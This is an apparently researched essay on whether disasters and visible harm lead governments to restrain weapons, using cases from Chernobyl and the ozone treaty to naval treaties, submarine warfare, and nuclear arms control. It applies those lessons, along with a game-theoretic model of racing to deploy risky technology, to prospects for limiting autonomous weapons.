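A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The radiation did no measurable harm, but about 140,000 people left the area. The accident exposed weaknesses in American regulation that Americans could fix themselves, and other governments were content to learn from it. Even its domestic effect is easy to exaggerate, because US safety rules were already tightening and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors before the accident, as AI Impacts notes. But the accident led the US nuclear industry to set up a body whose inspections became the model for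 a worldwide association after Chernobyl. A warning with no immediate international result can therefore still provide a model for later efforts.

Chernobyl is the best evidence for the claim that visible harm can bring restraint. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government had to admit the accident. About 30 people died within three months, and the World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated around 9,000 additional cancer deaths, a figure other experts dispute. By September, states had adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency already had staff who could draft treaties.

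The conventions required states only to notify each other of nuclear accidents that might cross borders and to help when one occurred. They did not require states to close reactors or build safer ones. The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be a hotline for reporting stray drones, which would be useful in a crisis but would not limit how many drones states could build.

Fukushima received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents. Japan shut down all its reactors, later restarting some, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. Together, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan, and when Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the main nuclear safety treaty, they settled for a declaration. Most of the damage was inside Japan, and the conventions from 1986 already covered notification and assistance. The remaining question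 was how safe each country's reactors had to be, and stricter standards would be expensive.

The response to ozone depletion is the best evidence against the claim that gradual harm does not bring restraint. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see the damage, the skin cancers would come years later, and no doctor could trace a particular tumour to a spray can. The harm was gradual in all three senses, yet governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

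The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985 was a shock, but governments had already adopted a framework treaty in Vienna two months earlier. The aircraft measurements that firmly tied the hole to CFCs came out two weeks after the meeting that produced the Montreal Protocol. Other factors also helped. The UN Environment Programme had spent years preparing for a treaty, the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The protocol also began with partial cuts, which governments tightened later.

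However, no country needed CFCs to defeat an enemy, and refrigerators work about as well with other gases. An army that gives up autonomous drones has to rely on remote control, which an enemy can jam. A cheap radio link that nobody could jam would be the closest equivalent to DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, and it might help a treaty more than another shocking video would.

COVID-19 was severe enough to test whether attention leads to reform. DeLeo and colleagues compared the number of cases in several outbreaks since 1995 with mentions of emerging diseases in the *New York Times* and the US Congressional Record. Only COVID-19 and SARS, a much smaller outbreak in 2003, had a statistically significant effect on both. Congress then passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. Almost all paid for treatment, testing or economic relief, and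 none reformed institutions to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues wrote during the crisis and expected deeper reforms after it. The dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory also made it harder for the United States and China to cooperate.

### When a shock leads to an agreement

Five conditions seem to have made agreement more likely in these cases. A trusted international body already existed, people could establish the cause, the harm crossed borders, the main governments had compatible interests, and someone had a workable solution ready. The last two correspond to Kingdon's streams of politics and policy.

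For autonomous weapons, only some conditions would favor restraint. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gives states a place to negotiate, although any one of them can block a decision, and campaigners have had proposals ready for years. But it may be impossible to establish what caused a particular death. Weapons often cause harm across borders, but usually on purpose, and the governments that own the most advanced weapons are seldom the ones attacked. Those governments' interests are the largest obstacle, because each hopes to gain from weapons it would like the others to give up.

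With five conditions and only five cases, it is easy to find an explanation for every outcome. The conditions also overlap, and some cases don't fit them. The proof about CFCs came late, and COVID-19 crossed every border when the WHO already existed to coordinate a response. The conditions are more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as a way to predict a treaty.

The choice of cases also introduces a bias. Chernobyl and the ozone hole are famous partly because treaties followed, and people forget most accidents that changed nothing. AI Impacts lists 12 events or types of event, from oil spills to unethical medical experiments, and only Chernobyl and the ozone hole led to new treaties. Even this wider list favors the claim that visible harm brings restraint, because it consists of events that activists used to argue for new policies. A fair test would start with every serious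 accident in a field, as DeLeo and colleagues tried to do with outbreaks, and count how many led to reform.

### When a disaster speeds up the race

A disaster can also increase demand for the weapon that caused it by showing that the weapon works. If a swarm destroyed an air base in ten minutes, air forces would want swarms of their own, even as campaigners called for a ban. AI Impacts lists the term "Sputnik moment", named after the first Soviet satellite, for an event that spurs a country to act, especially when it sees that a competitor has a capability it lacks.

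Fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow the race either. The finance scholar Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy a dangerous technology, with advanced AI as the main example. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the technology proves safe, D the loss to each player if it does not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

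deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. Suppose V is 100, π is 80 per cent and I is 10. If D is 100, going first is worth 50 and going second is worth −20. If a warning shot then convinces both players that D is 500, going first is worth −30 and going second is worth −100. The gap is 70 in both cases, so each player still wants to be first, even though it now expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region", and finds that the region grows as D does.

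The warning makes matters worse if each player trusts its own technology more than its rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. The advantage of going first then rises from 100 to 180 as D rises from 100 to 500. A general who blamed a disaster on careless programming by the enemy would reason in much the same way.

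Tan suggests that a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. Tan's example is a rule that anyone deploying a system must post a large deposit and lose it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Such a scheme is hard to imagine for weapons, because no authority could hold the deposit of a great power that was preparing for war.

Tan names autonomous weapons as a plausible case of this kind of race, but they don't fit the assumption that the player who comes second gets nothing. A state that fields drone swarms a year after its rival still has a useful weapon. If the winner gets 60 per cent of the prize and the other player 40, the advantage of racing over waiting in the original example shrinks from 70 to 6. If the second player's share rises to 45 per cent, waiting becomes the better choice. The size of the disaster still cancels out of the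 comparison, but a state gains much less by coming first.

The model also assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. If both could hold back, each would get 0, which is better than losing 30. Tan contrasts the model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) on players who have not yet started to race. Restraint among such players can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. A shock is therefore more likely to help if it comes before either army has deployed the weapons, and if each side can tell that the other is still waiting.

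## What past attempts to control weapons have in common

Past attempts to limit weapons are a closer comparison for autonomous weapons than oil spills or reactor accidents are. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) lists 44 such attempts, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Scharre, a former soldier and Pentagon official, directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a US research organisation where Lamberth also worked.

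Their summary table comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, and they give no rule for choosing the cases. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even without a written agreement. A treaty that changed nothing does not count as a success. They describe each result in a few words, and these descriptions fall into six groups.

| Result | Attempts | Examples |
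|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Expanding bullets; weapons on the Moon |
| Mostly successful | 9 | Chemical weapons since 1993; cluster munitions |
| Mixed or limited success | 4 | Incendiary weapons; missile exports |
| Worked for a time, then lapsed or collapsed | 6 | Large warships; intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows; submarines; bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

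Excluding those with unknown outcomes, 25 of 41 attempts, or 61 per cent, were at least mostly successful. That figure overstates how often arms control works, because states usually compete in weapons without trying to limit them, and some of the successes kept weapons out of places where few armies wanted them, such as the Moon and Antarctica. Only four of the 16 clear successes limited making or owning a weapon. The other 12 limited use or deployment, so they provide little evidence about how to stop an arms race.

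### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

Scharre and Lamberth explain the results with two broad factors. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel wounds, harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting a military balance or a social order. In the arming game described earlier, desirability is about whether both states would rather abstain than arm. Feasibility is about whether they can keep to a limit once they want one, and it depends on four things:

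- **Clarity.** Both sides can tell what the rule forbids and recognise a breach.
- **Ability to comply.** Armed forces can obey the rule in a real war, and are unlikely to break it by accident.
- **Verification.** Each side can see whether the other complies, through inspections or just by watching.
- **Number of states.** The fewer that have to agree, the better.

The United States and the Soviet Union could manage complicated missile treaties because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little, since states broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept to some informal understandings.

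Attempts to control a weapon usually fail when it is militarily useful. In 1097 and 1139, popes forbade the use of crossbows against Christians. Knights had good reason to hate a weapon that let a barely trained peasant kill them, but rulers wanted it for the same reason, and armies were using it widely by the end of the twelfth century. Japan, by contrast, almost gave up guns for about 250 years from 1607. Its government ordered at most about 300 a year, in a country with half a million samurai. Samurai culture prized the sword, but Scharre and Lamberth think the decisive reason was that Japan faced no serious enemy abroad and little revolt at home. Henry VIII of England limited guns to the rich in 1523, but dropped the rule 20 years later when he went to war with France.

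*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) lists six criteria that affect whether states accept limits on a weapon: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, states resist limits on weapons that work well, that their forces already use widely, and that cause wounds field hospitals can treat. Notoriety makes a limit more likely. The record on novel weapons is mixed, and powerful states often try to restrain disruptive weapons but rarely succeed.

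Rebecca Crootof lists eight factors that apply specifically to bans. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, has proved to be of little military use, and does nothing that other weapons can't do. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if earlier rules already cover the weapon, if campaigners and the public support it, and if enough of the right states join.

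Watts and Crootof both find that effectiveness matters most. Crootof calls the influence of campaigners and public opinion "far from decisive".

### Horror and the fear of reprisal

Scharre and Lamberth also give the motive for each attempt, which allows a rough test of whether visible harm brings restraint. Ten attempts with a known result aimed only to prevent unnecessary suffering, mainly among soldiers, and eight of these were at least mostly successful. Another eight aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, and only two of these were. Civilian deaths usually cause more public outrage than unusual battlefield wounds, so if outrage were the main cause of restraint, the attempts to protect civilians should have succeeded more often.

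The type of rule probably explains much of the difference. Most of the rules meant to protect civilians allowed armies to use the weapon in some circumstances, while the two that mostly worked, on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, were complete bans. Weapons that cause unusual wounds are also often easy to replace. Scharre and Lamberth do count horror as a factor, but states have been much less willing to give up nuclear weapons than chemical ones, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

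Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that fear of reprisal, not outrage, keeps states to their promises once a war begins. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democratic institutions made states somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy broke the rules.

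Reprisals can also come from ordinary soldiers. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing Germans found with one. The bayonet's horror mattered here because it provoked enemy soldiers, and Germany had other bayonets it could use instead.

If this account is right, restraint mostly protects those who can retaliate. The two imaginary neighbours, for example, kept the peace on their own border but sent drones to a civil war abroad.

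### A naval race limited to save money

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It fixed their total tonnage of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, and limited the number and size of the ships' guns. The five governments wanted to avoid a ruinously expensive race that would leave none of them with a lasting advantage; they did not consider battleships especially cruel.

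The treaty did not provide for inspections, probably because a country could not build a battleship without its rivals noticing. But the treaty left out cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so navies could keep competing in those. Talks to include them failed in 1927 and succeeded in 1930. Japan, which had long resented its smaller share, walked out of the next round in 1935, and the limits lapsed the following year.

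Rivals did agree to build less for 14 years, and public horror had little to do with it. Saving money is a weaker reason to limit autonomous weapons. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race, because the best estimates put AI at only about 1 per cent of the US military budget. At that level of spending, a government would save little by agreeing to a limit. A limit on autonomy would also be much harder to check.

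### Submarines and a rule they could not follow

Under the law of the sea before 1914, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and provide for the crew's safety. Surfacing to give a warning exposed a submarine to attack, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on or ram submarines, which made obeying the rules dangerous. In February 1915, after Britain had in effect blockaded Germany, Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning.

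In May 1915, a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. The harm was sudden and public, and everyone knew which kind of weapon had caused it. American outrage helped restrain Germany. In August, after another sinking and another protest, Germany ordered its commanders not to sink passenger ships without warning, and attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year. Germany presumably didn't want the United States to join its enemies. In January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, it accepted that risk and lifted the limits on its submarines. The United States declared war in April.

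After the war Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, and treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the rule that had already failed. In 1939 Germany again obeyed it at first and again stopped within weeks. The United States, which had protested strongly in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The attack was also a focusing event, but it focused Americans on winning the war rather than on restricting weapons. In the 2024 interview, Scharre used the American order to show how fast a shock can end restrictions.

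### Bombing cities

In 1907 states banned attacks on "undefended" towns, without foreseeing how little defences would do to stop bombers. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. The raids frightened the public, but they also led British air commanders to overestimate how useful bombing was. The commanders came to believe that heavier bombing would break an enemy's morale, and Britain invested in long-range bombers.

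The League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians in 1938. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland could do almost nothing to retaliate.

Germany and Britain were more careful with each other. This restraint weakened in May 1940, when German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain responded by bombing industrial and other military targets in German towns, although its bombers were too inaccurate to hit only those. On 24 August some German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides went on to attack civilians deliberately because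 each believed it was retaliating.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the escalation of bombing on an unclear rule and imperfect control. Because each side was already bombing some targets, the other could not tell a navigation error from a decision to escalate. Both sides also had poison gas, but they could keep it locked away, and any use would have been an obvious violation. Autonomous weapons pose the same problem as the bombers. If a drone's software mistook a school for a barracks, the victims could not know that nobody had ordered a strike on the school.

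### Scoring autonomous weapons

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states are unlikely to ban all military AI but may be able to limit particular uses. They assess military AI in general. The table applies their criteria to autonomous weapons and adds what has changed since 2022.

| Criterion | Position in 2022 | Since then | Does it favour a limit now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Uncertain, but expectations were high | The war in Ukraine has increased demand for drones that resist jamming | No |
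| Horribleness | Might stay unclear until armies used the weapons | Deaths remain hard to trace to autonomy | Slightly |
| Clarity | Poor, because the meaning of "AI" is vague | States agreed on a working description in September 2026 | Slightly |
| Ability to comply | Depends on the rule; a complete ban is simplest | Harder as armies come to rely on the weapons | No |
| Verification | Poor, because "smart" and "dumb" weapons look alike | No proven solution | No |
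| Number of states | Large, because the technology is widespread | About 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 | No |

The biggest change is in military value. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, thought states were unlikely to accept meaningful limits soon, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has reduced that uncertainty and made limits less likely. After a recent visit there, Scharre said in 2024 that Ukrainian companies were developing autonomy in response to jamming, and that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. This is the danger described earlier, that a weapon's visible success makes armies want it more.

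Controlling a weapon is easier before armies depend on it, but early rules can misjudge how the technology will develop. Scharre and Lamberth advise drafters to define a new weapon by its intended purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does, because technical details change. The September 2026 description of autonomous weapons is based on capability instead. Capability is harder to check, but using it makes it harder for a manufacturer to escape a rule by claiming a different purpose.

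Rules could instead cover things that outsiders can see. The ban on all armed drones discussed earlier would do this, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, building on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such an agreement is much more likely than a ban to win support and would reduce the risk of accidental clashes, but it would leave states free to build as many autonomous ships as they liked.

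The hardest choice is between a simple ban and detailed rules. Scharre said in the interview that a rule of "no autonomy" was probably no longer practical. But rules that allow autonomous weapons in some places or against some targets resemble the ones that failed for submarines and bombers. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* is more hopeful about such rules, partly because of the 1996 revision of the CCW's landmine rules, and argues that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Scharre and Lamberth consider those landmine rules a failure. However, none of the three countries has joined the complete ban on anti-personnel mines, so a simple ban on autonomous weapons may not attract the most important members.

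### Few cases and flexible scores

These patterns rest on judgements that others might make differently. Scharre and Lamberth already knew the outcomes when they decided which cases to include, whether each limit worked, and how useful and how horrible each weapon was. For example, they call the ban on expanding bullets largely successful, while Trabucco, who teaches military studies at the University of Copenhagen, cites the same ban to show how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak.

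The ban on expanding bullets is also awkward for the theory. Police forces use these bullets because they stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, so armies should have wanted to keep them. Scharre and Lamberth explain the ban partly by path dependence, meaning it built on an earlier ban on exploding bullets. That may be true, but it is an explanation after the fact.

Path dependence also means that the cases are not independent. Eight of the 44 concern poison, gas or germ weapons. The landmine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible, and many of the Cold War successes came from the single relationship between Washington and Moscow. There are therefore far fewer than 44 separate cases, too few to show how much each factor matters.

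How successful an attempt looks also depends on when it is judged. In 1945 the rules against bombing civilians looked worthless, but in 1977 states adopted a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that prohibits attacks meant to terrorise civilians. A 1923 draft that was never adopted would have done much the same. Other attempts may come to look less successful, as states have begun to leave long-standing weapons treaties.

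The list also has a selection bias, as the famous accidents do, because it leaves out any weapons that horrified people but that no one tried to limit.

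## What nuclear weapons show

The atomic bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, and people who expect visible destruction to bring restraint usually point to Hiroshima. But the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons after the bombings, and seven other countries now also have them.

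### Use and production after Hiroshima

On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the armed forces not to drop another atomic bomb without his approval, but American factories kept making bombs. Henry Wallace, a cabinet member, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. By then the Soviets were well into their own bomb project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had set up a committee under the security chief Lavrenty Beria to build a bomb as fast as possible. Soviet spies had reported on the American project for years, but Hiroshima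 proved that the weapon worked and that the United States would use it.

*Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, an online compilation, gives estimates for each country up to 2020. The figures for 2026 come from an updated version of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025).

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
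| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 2,632 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 37,591 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 47,642 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 62,924 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 30,114 |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 16,387 |
| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 | 10,176 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 9,745 |

These numbers exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the total including them peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and was 12,187 in early 2026.

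Between 1955 and 1965 the world's nuclear stockpile grew fourteenfold, even though the damage from nuclear weapons was already known. American occupation authorities censored Japanese reports about the bombings, but in 1946 the *New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors, and officials had far more detailed studies. Fear of destruction was a reason to build, because each side wanted enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States also saw nuclear weapons as a cheaper way to defend Western Europe than matching the Soviet army.

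### Deterrence, taboo and luck

Deterrence is the most common explanation for why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. From the 1960s at the latest, neither superpower could expect to attack the other and escape devastating retaliation. Deterrence explains their restraint towards each other fairly well, but it explains less well why the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and why the Soviet Union left Afghanistan, rather than use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. Fear that another nuclear power would step in may partly explain their restraint in these wars.

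Nuclear weapons have also failed to prevent some attacks on countries that own them. China sent troops against American forces in Korea in 1950. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably already had the bomb, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had hundreds of warheads. The attackers seem to have judged, correctly, that nobody would answer a limited war with a nuclear strike.

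In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald puts more weight on morality. She argues that revulsion at nuclear weapons grew into a norm so strong that American leaders came to see using them as almost unthinkable. The book compares decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Some of its best evidence comes from officials who disliked the norm. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that a false distinction set atomic weapons apart from others, and he wanted the government to break it down. His complaint is evidence that the moral objection was getting in the way.

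But leaders often had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons, too. During the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had a small team work out what nuclear weapons could do to Iraqi troops in the desert. The team found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of weapons. When a weapon is both horrifying and of little use on the battlefield, a leader's decision to reject it is weak evidence that either the horror or the impracticality decided the matter. No nuclear-armed state has yet had to choose between breaking the taboo and being conquered, and surveys suggest that many Americans would approve of a nuclear strike in some circumstances.

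The third explanation is luck. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain had lost contact with Moscow and, by one account, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Members of the crew later disagreed about how close they came to firing. On the same day, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory by mistake. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the US early-warning computers and looked like a massive Soviet attack until officers checked the radar and satellite data. Our World in Data counts more than a dozen close calls, some accidental and others deliberate.

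It is hard to tell from 81 years without nuclear war how lucky the world has been. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 92 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 44 per cent, and at 2 per cent a year 19 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but it is consistent both with deterrence and taboo having made the world very safe and with ordinary good luck.

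The close calls can be read more hopefully, since somebody caught the mistake each time. But this sometimes depended on one or two people hesitating, and people would not have that chance with a weapon that fires by itself.

### The Cuban crisis and the hotline

The Cuban crisis began when an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction on the island in October 1962. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. The crisis ended after 13 days, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

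The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments without causing the disaster they feared, so it comes close to what writers on AI mean by a warning shot. It also exposed how slowly the two governments communicated, a problem that was easy to fix. A letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October 1962 took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full, and two days later Moscow broadcast its acceptance of a settlement on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. They used it in 1967 to explain their fleets' movements during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

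The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but it did not limit any weapons. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from an Indian disarmament coalition, puts the world total at 30,914 warheads in 1962 and 36,592 in 1964. Some of this growth came from orders the United States had placed before the crisis. The crisis itself probably contributed to the Soviet buildup. The Soviet Union had only about 3,300 warheads in 1962, against more than 27,000 American ones, and its leaders had just been forced to back down in public. A Soviet diplomat reportedly told an American official afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. By 1985 the Soviet stockpile was more than ten times its 1962 size.

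### Measuring fallout

An earlier accident also contributed to the 1963 test ban that followed the crisis. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. The accident made fallout a public issue around the world.

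Fallout was mostly a gradual harm, and most people who absorbed it had no such warning. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, settled on grass, passed through cows into milk, and ended up in children's bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. The amounts were too small for anyone to feel. If cancers followed, they would come years later, and no doctor could trace one to a particular test.

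Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis measured fallout from nuclear tests by asking families to send in their children's baby teeth. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. Eric Reiss, a physician, presented results to the US Senate in support of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Studies in several European countries also found sharp increases in strontium-90, followed by sharp falls once the treaty was in force.

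The tooth survey's effect on policy is hard to separate from other influences. The wider protest against fallout is more likely than the survey to have influenced President Eisenhower's temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests, since the halt began in November 1958 and the survey's first results came out in 1961. The Missouri Encyclopedia, however, suggests that the survey and local activism probably contributed. The measurements could have made a difference by 1963. In his *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), President Kennedy listed reducing the risk and fear of fallout among the treaty's benefits, alongside national security and lower world tension.

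### Why the ban left out underground tests

Negotiators had tried for years to ban all tests, but they disagreed about how many inspections each side should allow. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and a state might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley explains that muffling was possible, but estimates of how well it would work depended on assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete ban picked the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

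The two sides left underground tests out of the ban. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, and the negotiators then needed only 12 days. On 25 July 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere was harmful, but it also exposed cheating because it drifted across borders, where another country's aircraft could collect it. This helped governments ban the tests that worried the public most without letting inspectors into their territory. A drone that chooses its own targets leaves no similar residue for other countries to detect.

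The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) shows the effect on testing, listing tests above and below ground separately for each year. The table below gives totals for the ten years on either side of 1963.

| Tests by all countries | 1953–1962 | 1964–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water | 420 | 51 |
| Underground | 94 | 575 |
| Total | 514 | 626 |

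Testing moved underground and did not slow down. The remaining 51 tests above ground were all French or Chinese, and neither country had signed the treaty. The comparison is a little unfair to the ban because the earlier decade includes almost three years in which the main powers had stopped testing, though it also includes a rush of 178 tests in 1962. The longer record supports the same conclusion, since 1,456 of the 2,056 nuclear tests in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, or about 71 per cent, took place after 1963.

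The test ban worked well as a public health measure. A fully contained underground test releases very little fallout, the United Nations notes, though some tests leaked. The ban did little to limit weapons, since engineers could go on testing new warhead designs underground. It may even have made further limits harder to win. The historian Paul Boyer found that American public concern about nuclear weapons faded quickly after 1963, although the stockpiles were still growing. Once the treaty had largely kept fallout out of people's food, there was less pressure to deal with the rest of the arms race.

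A treaty banning all nuclear tests came only in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the main powers had collected decades of test data. Its worldwide monitoring system draws on methods that an international group of scientists had spent 20 years developing. The treaty is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that only North Korea has carried out a nuclear test explosion this century.

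### Limiting the spread

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine, the highest number yet (Our World in Data, 2025), but the spread has been much slower than Kennedy feared.

The main agreement on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced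 in 2003 that it was leaving.

A few states have given up weapons they already had. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before admitting in 1993 that they had existed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and agreed to return them to Russia.

Fear of nuclear war helped make the NPT possible, but the treaty also suited the countries that had the bomb, because it kept rivals from getting one. That is why the United States and the Soviet Union could work together on it during the Cold War. Washington protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, so they needed the bomb less, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. The leading military powers could probably reach a similar agreement to keep autonomous weapons away from terrorists. That would not restrain their own programmes, just as the NPT did not stop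 the five recognised powers from adding more than 20,000 warheads to the world total between 1970 and the mid-1980s.

### Limits between Washington and Moscow

The first US-Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers but not how many warheads each missile could carry. Both sides then fitted their missiles with several warheads each. A 1987 treaty abolished intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut the long-range forces. That autumn Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also promised, without a treaty, to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons.

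The world's stockpile fell by more than half between 1985 and 1995. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit arms control agreements for today's lower numbers, although most of the reduction took place in the 1990s. The treaties did not cover short-range weapons or those in storage, and they did not require either side to destroy warheads, as Kristensen and Norris explain in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013). The end of the Cold War is the simplest explanation for the timing. The horror of nuclear weapons does not explain it, because they were no less horrible in 1965, when the stockpile was growing.

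Inspections followed a similar course. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. Vulnerability seems more important than trust, since Washington and Moscow had little trust in each other in 1972.

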